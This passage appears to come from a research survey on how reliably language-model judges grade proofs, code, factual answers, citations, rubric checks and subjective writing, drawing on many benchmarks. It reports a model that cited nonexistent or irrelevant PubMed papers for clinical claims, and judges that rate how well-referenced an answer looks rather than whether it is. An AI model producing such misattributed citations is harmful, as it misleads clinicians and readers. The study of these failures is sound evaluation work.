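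Agreement among repeated verdicts from one judge doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct either. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a judge voted on each proof eight times, and people checked 600 proofs in six subjects. They found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs that passed all eight votes and 30% of those that passed seven. The paper's figures imply that a judge requiring all eight votes would accept about 79% of correct proofs and 7% of wrong ones, nearly the same as under Grayzel's stricter rule.

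Partial credit is harder to assign than a pass or a fail. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7 and gave the same mark 58% of the time. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.76, and none of the 20 models matched the experts' marks that closely. On graduate-level proofs about graphs, *GTBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.48 to 0.64 between a judge and individual experts. The judge seemed to miss subtle errors in definitions when the proofs were long.

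Reference solutions also have a drawback when many proofs are acceptable. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares a model's grading of student proofs with that of teaching assistants. Two human graders agreed on the quality of 87% of the solutions, but the model agreed with them on only 63% to 67%. The model often found real mistakes and penalized them more heavily than the assistants did. It sometimes gave lower marks to students whose approach differed from the instructor's.

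### Reading code and running it

Many judges grade programs only by reading them. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges this way on 5,352 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. Each pair consisted of two programs for a competition problem, two repairs of a faulty program, or two proposed tests. A test is an input and the output that a correct program should give. The researchers had already identified the right answers by running the programs and comparing the proposed outputs with known ones.

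Scores are percentages averaged over both orders of the answers, so guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |
| Self-Taught 70B | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 |

The top three are reasoning models. Qwen3-8B is far smaller than Self-Taught 70B, a model trained specifically as a judge, but it did much better on programs and repairs. It was only slightly better than guessing on tests. The researchers also sorted the pairs by how many of the best judges got them right, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 62% to 69% on the hardest group. Some low scores are inevitable there, because the group consists of the pairs that the fewest of those judges got right.

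Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points. Grading each answer separately avoids this problem, but when judges rated programs this way on a scale from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied.

The later version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that different variable names and misleading comments, which don't affect what a program does, also changed every judge's verdicts. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon et al., 2026) found that judges had similar weaknesses across five programming languages. The judges remained vulnerable even when the prompt told them to write test cases before scoring.

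A judge that writes a test but doesn't run it still has to predict what the program will do. Running the program produces the actual output, even if the comments in the code describe it incorrectly.

Running a program is only useful if someone knows what the output should be. Working this out for a large input may require a correct program, which the judge lacks. But a judge that can't write a fast program can often write a slow one. If the task is to find the largest sum of adjacent numbers in a list, the judge could add up every possible run of numbers in a short list and compare the largest total with the candidate's output. Repeating this on thousands of random short lists would expose many errors, but it would miss errors that appear only on long lists and wouldn't reveal that a program is too slow.

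## Hard factual questions and long answers

A judge can test a program by running it, but it can't test most facts that way. Suppose a question asks what year a country joined a treaty, and the candidate model answers 1974. The year doesn't follow from anything in the question, so a judge that doesn't know it can't work it out. Reasoning for longer may help the judge recall a fact it learned imperfectly, or notice that 1974 conflicts with another date in the answer, but it can't supply a fact the judge never learned. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning models improved least on JudgeBench's knowledge questions.

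A judge that doesn't know the correct answer can still grade how a response reads, but a wrong response can read well. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes a question about what homeowners usually pay to build a second floor. The candidate system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this careful reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

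A better judge doesn't make up for a missing source. The same paper tested three judges on statements labelled as supported or unsupported by a source. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy (the same as AUC for yes-or-no verdicts) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

### What length adds

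Small error rates add up over a long answer because it contains many claims. Suppose a report makes 20 factual claims, all true, and a judge checks each one separately. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of one another, it will flag at least one claim in 64% of such reports (1 − 0.95²⁰).

A single score that averages over all the claims in an answer can hide a serious error, even if the judge notices it. A medical report with 19 true claims and one wrong dose is 95% accurate, but the wrong dose may matter more than everything else in it.

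Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because nothing in the text marks them. Detecting one requires knowledge of what a complete answer would contain. Citations make an answer look easy to check, but a judge that can't look up the cited paper can't verify that it exists or supports the claim.

### Citations in clinical answers

Language models often cite the wrong papers. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to support every clinical claim with an identifier from PubMed, a database of medical research. It produced 577 different identifiers. About 6% didn't exist, 79% belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 15% belonged to relevant papers.

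The researchers then tested whether judges could recognize verifiable answers. GPT-4.1 answered each of 36 questions about three pairs of easily confused neuromuscular diseases three times: from memory, with source texts, and with a database that links each fact to a PubMed identifier. Three judges (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku) rated each of the 108 answers from 1 to 5 for how verifiable it was. In a second round, the judges also received a report on which cited papers existed, their titles and whether they were relevant.

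| How GPT-4.1 answered | Judges' average rating without citation report | With citation report |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| With source texts | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| With the linked database | 4.59 | 4.65 |

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was −0.09 in the first round and 0.89 in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that judges without citation data rate how well referenced an answer looks.

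But missing data can't be the whole explanation. The answers from memory contained almost no PubMed identifiers, which a judge could see without looking anything up. The judges may have taken "verifiable" to mean medically plausible. Alpha may also be low partly because most ratings were near the top of the scale, which left few differences to agree on. In the second round, the judges could read in the report which citations were relevant, so they had little left to decide.

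Three neurologists, who didn't know which system had written each answer, rated the database answers 0.67 to 1.65 points more verifiable than the answers from memory. The citation report made the judges agree with one another, but its effect on their agreement with clinicians is less clear. On 72 answers scored by a senior neurologist and a trainee, the correlation between the clinicians' and the judges' verifiability ratings was 0.30 without the report and 0.25 with it. On a smaller set scored by two senior neurologists, the correlation was 0.73 when the judges had the report. The trainee had marked some answers down for citing facts that every specialist knows, which may explain part of the difference.

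The correlation for completeness on the 72 answers was only 0.12, both with and without the report. Checking an answer's citations doesn't reveal what the answer left out.

A cited paper can be relevant without supporting the claim. GPT-4.1 compared 200 claims from the database answers with the abstracts of the cited papers. The reported 99% agreement includes every claim that the abstract didn't contradict. GPT-4.1 found direct support for 53%. Even that figure may be too high, since *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges accepted claims that the cited passage didn't justify.

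### Judging against a supplied document

A judge given the source document does not need to know the facts beforehand, but it still has to read closely. ContextualJudgeBench, built by Xu and colleagues, tests this with 2,000 pairs of answers. The source documents average about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the answers about 100. Judges must check, in order, whether it was right to answer or to decline, whether the document supports the answer, whether the answer is complete, and whether it is concise.

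The best judge, o1, averages 55.3%, but its scores vary widely between criteria. The table gives order-consistent accuracy in percent, so a judge that guessed at random separately for each order would score 25%.

| What makes the better answer better | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question the document can answer | 96.0 | 92.0 | 64.0 |
| Declines a question the document can't answer | 48.4 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
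| Supported by the document (questions) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| Supported by the document (summaries) | 59.2 | 50.4 | 50.8 |
| More complete (questions) | 48.4 | 41.2 | 39.6 |
| More complete (summaries) | 63.7 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
| More concise (questions) | 15.3 | 20.4 | 12.9 |
| More concise (summaries) | 27.0 | 26.2 | 22.5 |

The two conciseness rows lower o1's average considerably; without them, it would be 66.7%. o1 was good at finding unsupported statements in answers to questions, where the documents averaged 414 tokens, but much worse at finding them in summaries, where the documents averaged 1,754 tokens.

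The first two rows suggest that o1 preferred substantive answers over refusals, whether or not the document contained the answer. Skywork-70B, a model trained as a judge, showed a stronger preference. It scored 82.4% on the answerable questions and 11.2% on the unanswerable ones, compared with 100% and 0% for a judge that always rejected refusals.

Judges also made some correct choices for the wrong reasons. Xu and his co-authors had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and check whether each correct choice rested on the intended criterion. When they counted a choice as correct only if it did, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. Telling the judges which single criterion to apply helped only slightly. A majority vote of three judges rarely beat the best of the three, and taking ten verdicts from the same judge made little difference.

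Accuracy also tended to fall as answers got longer, but this is hard to interpret because the longest answers probably came mostly from the conciseness pairs, where judges did badly for another reason.

### Finding one flaw in a conversation

Newer judges still differ greatly in how well they can locate a single flaw. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of conversations that GPT-5.5 wrote about machine-learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. In each pair, one conversation has a flaw in a single turn. There are seven types of flaw. For example, the assistant might contradict itself, invent an answer that isn't in the document or refuse a question that the document does answer. A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. In a five-turn conversation, a random guess has a 1 in 70 chance of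 being right.

The researchers gave 21 judges Elo ratings by treating each pair of conversations as an opponent. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1,867. Claude Opus 4.7 had 1,510 and gpt-oss-20B came last with 762. On a pair that GPT-5.5 gets right half the time, these ratings imply that Gemini would be right 63% of the time and Opus about 11%. The ratings don't measure how often a judge would be right on ordinary conversations, because the researchers dropped every pair on which all judges succeeded or all failed.

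Weak judges labeled too many flaws "evasion" and too few "unnecessary refusal". In one case, the share labeled "evasion" was 41.6 percentage points too high. The judges may have relied on the answer's wording, since they could spot vagueness there but could recognize an unnecessary refusal only if they knew that the document contained the answer.

The ranking depends partly on which model wrote the conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. On JudgeBench, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on pairs built from its own answers. This may be because JudgeBench uses mistakes a model made unintentionally and could repeat as a judge, while RankJudge uses flaws the model planted on purpose.

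Some of the labels are also unreliable. Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand and found that 17 were mislabelled or ambiguous. Most were among the pairs that judges found hardest, so the team dropped the hardest 5% from the final benchmark.

### Agreement with experts

In an early comparison, a language-model judge agreed more with ordinary users than with experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 requests for advice in dietetics and 25 in mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 both answered them, and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared the same pairs in their own fields, as did ten ordinary users for each field.

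| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and ordinary users | 80% | 80% |

With 25 requests per field, a difference of four percentage points is one request, so the results are very weak evidence that telling GPT-4 to act as an expert helps.

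One psychologist explained that an answer was harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues report that GPT-4 often missed such problems and tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. The experts often preferred short answers, partly because too much information can confuse or worry a patient.

In a newer comparison, model judges noticed an omission but treated it less seriously than one of the experts did. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) covers essays from the Thai bar exam. One essay reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive legal provision. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all mentioned the missing citation and gave the essay 5.5, 6 and 5.5 respectively. The human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. Their average of 5.3 is close to the models' marks, but none of the examiners gave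 a mark near it. The disagreement was over how heavily to penalize the omission, and knowing more law wouldn't necessarily settle it.

### Grading with retrieved evidence

If a judge doesn't know a fact, a search may find it. The judge can then compare the answer with evidence instead of relying on memory. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* introduces a method called FactForm, which works in four steps:

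1. A model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, so that a wrong answer can't influence what it looks for.
2. The model turns the most relevant passages into a short note, or reports that they don't settle the question.
3. The judge fills in a fixed form on whether the answer matches a reference answer, whether the note supports it, and whether it contains a serious error.
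4. A program converts the form into a score. An answer that matches a reference gets full marks, whatever the note says. If it doesn't match, the note usually decides, and the judge's own knowledge counts only when the note is silent.

The researchers designed the last step to avoid wrongful rejections like those described earlier, which came mostly from incomplete references.

The researchers tested FactForm on 998 new answers to general-knowledge questions. People checked the facts for 400 of them. The table compares FactForm with the best judge that saw only the references. The first row is the average score given to wrong answers, and the second is the average amount by which correct answers fell short of full marks.

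| | References only | FactForm |
|---|---|---|
| Error on wrong answers | 0.027 | 0.073 |
| Error on correct answers | 0.198 | 0.082 |
| Average of the two | 0.112 | 0.077 |
| AUC | 0.894 | 0.985 |

FactForm was more lenient with wrong answers but much fairer to correct ones. Its advantage came entirely from answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked as wrong, about 30% of which were factually correct. On answers those labels marked as right, the references-only judge had a lower average error (0.192 compared with 0.244). Retrieval is therefore most useful when the references are incomplete or out of date.

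The retrieved facts account for only part of the improvement. Without them, FactForm's average error was 0.087, still below 0.112. The judge model had probably already learned many of these general-knowledge facts in training, so retrieval might help more with obscure ones, if Wikipedia covers them. The test also used only short answers. With GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge model, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the references-only judges.

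Judges can also be too strict for reasons other than incomplete references. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and two of the paper's authors graded the same answers using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The model rejected 15% of the answers that the human graders accepted, and accepted 3% of those they rejected. It sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but could have been more specific.

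A judge needs the right evidence, but not all of it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document of the same length did more harm, raising false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

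Feedback from an uninformed judge can also make answers worse. When a system revised its answers to factual questions using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the source, the answers became less accurate. In a harsher test, where the judge didn't see the user's instructions, the share of instructions that the answers followed fell from 84% to 70%. Just telling the system to revise raised the share to 87%.

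### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad verdict with many small checks. For an essay on inflation, the judge might check whether it defines inflation and whether it gives the correct rate for 2022. Each check is easier than judging the whole essay, and the judge can spot omissions because the rubric lists what the essay should include.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, argues that with a rubric, cheap judges grade as well as expensive ones. The study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote answers and graded all of them. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. Two more expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper ones.

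The official answer mattered more than the rest of the rubric. On twelve of the questions, Lin removed parts of the grading material and measured reliability, meaning the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer and 0.628 with neither. Without the official answer, scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks, and reasoning effort began to affect the grading.

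Lin measured how far apart judges scored different answers to the same question. When the official answer was removed, the spread of scores stayed the same for a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could solve themselves, but fell to 30% to 36% of its original size for questions they could check only against the official answer. This is direct evidence that derivations and facts differ in this way, though it comes from only five questions.

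No person graded the answers, so the study measures whether the judges agree with one another, not whether their scores are correct. The judges gave empty answers zero and official answers nearly full marks. But even with detailed rubrics, they gave all six sets of essays almost the same scores, so either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found more errors in a larger study with human labels, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They built RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 rubric checks. Two groups of people labelled every check independently and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers then resolved the rest. Some checks concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The others concern records of a coding system's work, which include every tool it used and average 49,400 tokens.

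| Balanced accuracy (%) | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges are about as accurate as individual people, but Peng and colleagues call the remaining noise substantial. Whether it matters depends on how the results are used. Suppose a rubric has 20 points and a judge gets each one right 94.7% of the time, with independent errors. It will get all 20 right on only 34% of answers. The total score will usually be off by no more than a point or two, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But if one of the points is a safety requirement, the judge will be wrong about it in roughly one of every 19 answers.

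Judge size also mattered more in RuVerBench than in Lin's study, especially for coding. Two thirds of Lin's questions came with official answers, and the graded answers were short, averaging about 230 to 520 characters depending on the model that wrote them. In RuVerBench, a judge has to find the relevant evidence in a long text, and a small model may miss it even with a clear rubric.

Two common mistakes by judges were accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement and adding a requirement that the rubric didn't contain. In one example of the first, a coding assistant had to keep its instructions secret. It correctly refused to reveal a password-like key, but quoted the secret rule as its reason. The judge passed the answer because it had protected the key.

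Checking several points at once saves money but can reduce accuracy. On the coding records, every judge tested did worse when it checked four or five points together, often by more than ten percentage points. Repeating a check and taking a majority vote helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

Adding different judges helps less than one might expect because they often make the same mistakes. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Opus shared 16.1% of their errors on research reports, which Peng and her colleagues consider low. But if this figure is the errors two judges share as a percentage of all the errors either makes, independent judges with the same accuracies would share only about 4%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern on health questions. When the decision model Jev got a rubric check wrong, three language-model judges made the same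 mistake 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected by chance. Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous requirements or wrong labels.

### Who writes the rubric

Neither study tests grading when nobody knows the answer. In Lin's study, the exam boards had already done the difficult part by writing the rubrics and official answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol extracted from their published documents. In RuVerBench, people wrote the rubrics, and the researchers removed about 6% of the requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to check. One such requirement asked for the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date or source.

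If a language model writes the rubric from memory, that model, rather than the judge, has to know the correct answer. A judge that follows a rubric with the wrong dose of a drug will penalize every answer that gives the right dose. Different judges may agree perfectly when they use this rubric, and majority voting won't help because they all follow the same mistake. In finance experiments by Krumdick and his co-authors, judges graded less reliably with slightly wrong reference answers than with no reference.

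A judge with access to the sources can check some rubric requirements without knowing the correct answer, such as whether each figure has a source, whether the source contains that figure, and whether the conclusion contradicts the evidence. An answer can pass all of these checks and still be wrong if its sources are wrong or it leaves out better evidence.

An expert can correct a rubric once and reuse it for thousands of answers, which takes far less time than grading them all. That works only if the expert knows what a good answer must contain, and experts may disagree. The Thai examiner who gave the essay a 1 would probably have made the missing provision essential, while the two who gave it a 7 and an 8 would not.

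## Comparisons of taste, style and values

When Thai bar examiners gave the same essay different marks, no statute could show which mark was right. Many questions of taste have no single right answer at all. Two readers can prefer different short stories, both free of errors, without either reader being mistaken. A judge's accuracy then depends on whose choice counts as correct, which could be that of the user who asked for the story, a randomly chosen reader or the majority of a panel.

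### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Suppose 70% of raters prefer story A to story B. A judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time, and no judge can do better on this pair. Two randomly chosen raters agree only if both prefer A or both prefer B, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The judge therefore agrees with raters 12 percentage points more often than they agree with each other, just by siding with the majority.

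*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that, on subjective tasks, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as often as people agree with one another. A judge can exceed the human rate by consistently choosing the answer most people prefer. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. The highest rate a judge could reach would be about 89% if the experts split in the same proportion on every pair of answers, or 81% if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. GPT-4 may have been close to the highest possible rate or a few points below it, but its higher agreement rate doesn't show that it had better judgment than the experts.

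Comparing a judge with a majority vote inflates its apparent reliability further. In the example, a judge that always picks A matches the majority of three raters 78% of the time, while a fourth rater matches that majority only 61% of the time. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with the majority vote of human annotators (kappa 0.48) and experts with one another (0.724), then reports that the judge reaches 67% of human agreement. The majority vote was easier to match than individual experts, so the judge's real shortfall is probably larger.

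*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing judges and people only in pairs. Five judges and three people scored the same 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table gives average correlations.

| Criterion | People with people | Judges with people | Judges with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
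| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 |

The judges came close to human agreement on task quality, which covers requirements that a reader can check. On linguistic acceptability, they agreed with people only 58% as well as people agreed with one another. Human disagreement can't explain that shortfall, because the people's ratings had something in common that the judges missed. Whether an answer invents facts isn't a matter of taste, although the researchers also call hallucinations a subjective criterion, and the judges may have lacked the knowledge to recognize them. If the researchers had compared the judges with the average of the three raters, the correlation for task quality would have been 0.519, which would have made the judges seem better than people.

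### Creative writing without obvious errors

A judge can often pick the better of two stories by noticing that the other has mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such clues when they built WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and the prompts covered 51 kinds of writing, from poetry to product manuals. An automatic screen discarded about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality.

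The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths weren't very different. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. One of the three annotators could still disagree with the label, so even a perfect judge of general taste might not score 100%.

| Type of judge | Models | Average (%) | Lowest and highest in one language (%) |
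|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that only give a score | 4 | 52.7 | 46.8–62.6 |
| Reward models that write out reasoning | 3 | 64.6 | 50.3–81.8 |
| Prompted general-purpose models | 14 | 53.9 | 42.0–68.7 |

Ying and her co-authors contrast 52.7% for the score-only models with 81.8% for those that reason first. But the 81.8% comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, in English. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two reasoning models averaged 58% over both languages.

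The lower average is also uncertain, because two of the four score-only models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. *RMGAP* (2026) found the opposite pattern on a different set of writing tasks, where a score-only model scored 67.7% and one that writes out its reasoning scored 62.4%. The evidence that reasoning improves taste is therefore weak. Among the prompted judges, reasoning models did no better than the others.

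Scores varied widely by genre, from 18.2% for one reward model on Chinese poetry to 92% for another on English poetry. Small samples explain some of this variation. The percentages for Chinese poetry imply only about 11 pairs, so 18.2% means two right. A judge that guessed at random would score that low about 3% of the time, and the benchmark reports more than 300 scores by genre, so a few could be this low by chance.

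Other low scores are harder to explain by chance. OpenAI's o3 picked the annotators' choice on only 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs, a score so low that random guessing would almost never produce it. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%, and their average was 32%. This is weak evidence because there were only about 23 scripts, but it suggests that the judges shared a preference for something the annotators disliked.

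Newer judges haven't improved much. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* tested several on a sample of the same pairs, showing the answers in both orders. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4%, GLM-5.1 59.1% and the much smaller Qwen3-32B, with reasoning, 63.9%. Giving the judges a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% but didn't raise the other three scores. On JudgeBench, by contrast, where one answer is objectively wrong, the best scores rose from 64% to about 95% in two years.

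### Everyday preferences

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied ordinary users instead of trained annotators. They took 10,794 English comparisons from Chatbot Arena, all on creative or everyday requests that didn't call for technical accuracy. Two annotators reviewed 50 of these and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases.

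The researchers then tested seven reward models on these preferences and on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness. The models' scores ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on the users' choices. The model that did worst on RewardBench 2 predicted users' choices better than three models that had scored 6 to 13 points higher on that benchmark.

The two ranges aren't directly comparable. Guessing gives 25% on a RewardBench 2 question with four answers and 50% on a choice between two, so the second test leaves less room for models to differ. The highest achievable score on the second test may also be well below 100%. Each label is one user's vote, and if 70% of users would have voted the same way on a typical pair, the best model's 68.7% would be close to the maximum. Measuring that agreement would require several users to vote on each pair.

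To learn what users wanted, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest reasons for preferring each answer. They sorted the reasons into two groups by meaning, but the groups were almost unrelated to which answer had won. Some users like detail, for example, while others like brevity. When the prompt stated a reason that favored one answer, GPT-4.1 picked that answer 92% of the time, and a small model trained for the task picked it 97%.

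These high scores show that a judge can apply a stated criterion, but not that it can guess what a user wants, because GPT-4o had seen both answers and written each reason to favor one of them. The choice of criterion can also nearly reverse a ranking of models. The rankings for users who want long answers and for users who want short ones had a Kendall's tau of −0.83, where −1 is an exact reversal.

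### Choosing the best of four answers

A judge can agree moderately well with reference scores and still be little help in choosing an answer. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Each answer came with a reference score between 0 and 1, which Landesberg took as given. The measure of success is recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieves:

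recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best answer − random choice)

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but its recovery was only 21%. For example, if four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice is worth 0.74 on average, and closing 21% of the gap to the best answer raises that to about 0.78. GPT-5 found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

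Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which also inflate a pooled AUC. The correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.27. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt an identical score 67% of the time.

In some of those ties, the judge did prefer one answer. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, including 3,662 that it had scored as ties although the reference scores differed. It picked the better answer in 78.5% of those ties. Over all 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21% to 61%, helped by 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad. But in a smaller test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer.

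The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the format. With single grading on a sample of 500 prompts, recovery was 69% for GPT-5.2, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 19% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures measure how well each judge reproduced the reference scores, which may differ from what the users would have chosen.

### Verdicts about values

Judges agree well with people on questions of value when someone has already written down the standard. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges and three annotators decided whether answers followed a documented norm of a particular country. The judges' kappas with the annotators were 0.72 and 0.73, although the judges accepted about 49% of the answers and the annotators 59%. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested whether chatbot replies broke the rules in a rubric and found a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and individual annotators, compared with 0.76 among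 the annotators.

Written standards still leave borderline cases. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and collected four chatbots' answers to each. Two of the researchers labelled each of the 4,496 answers as aligned with the Declaration, misaligned, partially aligned or not applicable. A partially aligned answer might affirm a right while supporting a policy that undermines it.

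Four judges then labelled the answers as aligned or misaligned. The best, GPT-4o-mini with four examples in its prompt, reached an F1 of 89.8%, averaged over the two labels. It labelled 90% of the aligned answers and 12% of the misaligned ones as aligned, and its AUC was 0.89. But this test covered only the 3,356 answers with clear labels. Raad and colleagues left out the partially aligned answers and analyzed 711 of them separately.

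The main result leaves out 711 borderline answers, so it covers only the easier part of the task. GPT-4o-mini was right on 90% of the clear cases. If the borderline answers had counted, it would have been right on at most 74% of the total, because it had no way to label them correctly. This drop is partly due to the two-label format, but anyone who uses such a judge on real answers will meet borderline cases.

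The exclusion also hid how much the judges differed. With the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini labeled 62.3% of the borderline answers misaligned, while Fanar, a Qatari model, labeled 90.8% of them aligned. Gemini and Grok were close to an even split. The choice of judge would therefore determine whether a chatbot that gave many such answers was rated a frequent or a rare violator of human rights. Adding examples to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not change the judges' order from strictest to most lenient.

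Even the clear labels depend on contestable readings of the Declaration. One question asked whether police should patrol some neighborhoods more heavily because of crime statistics. Three chatbots said yes, and the researchers labelled all three answers misaligned because such patrols can reinforce discrimination. Other readers might accept those answers, and a judge that accepted them would be wrong only by the researchers' standard. The two annotators agreed on 82% of a sample of 270 answers, but they had also written the questions, so other experts might agree with them less often.

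*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that when a judge model must give a verdict on a case with no determinate answer, the model makes the value judgment itself, though the result appears to follow from the rubric. The UDHRBench judges are a clear example. A "borderline" label would at least show people which cases they need to decide.

### Poor taste or the wrong target

Researchers draw two different conclusions from language-model judges' low scores on subjective tasks. One is that the judges lack taste. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's shared preferences written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts with real-world verdicts, such as paper acceptances, magazine selections and votes on jokes. They predicted these verdicts both by using computer programs and a language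 model's scores of the texts against written criteria, and by training a model directly on the texts and verdicts.

Spangher and colleagues estimate that the written criteria captured at least 85% of what the trained model could predict in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. People's choices therefore followed some patterns that a model could learn from examples but that the researchers couldn't put into instructions. If these patterns can't be written down, a better prompt or rubric won't fully fix a judge's taste. The researchers ruled out several other explanations for the remainder, but they don't claim that it is all tacit knowledge.

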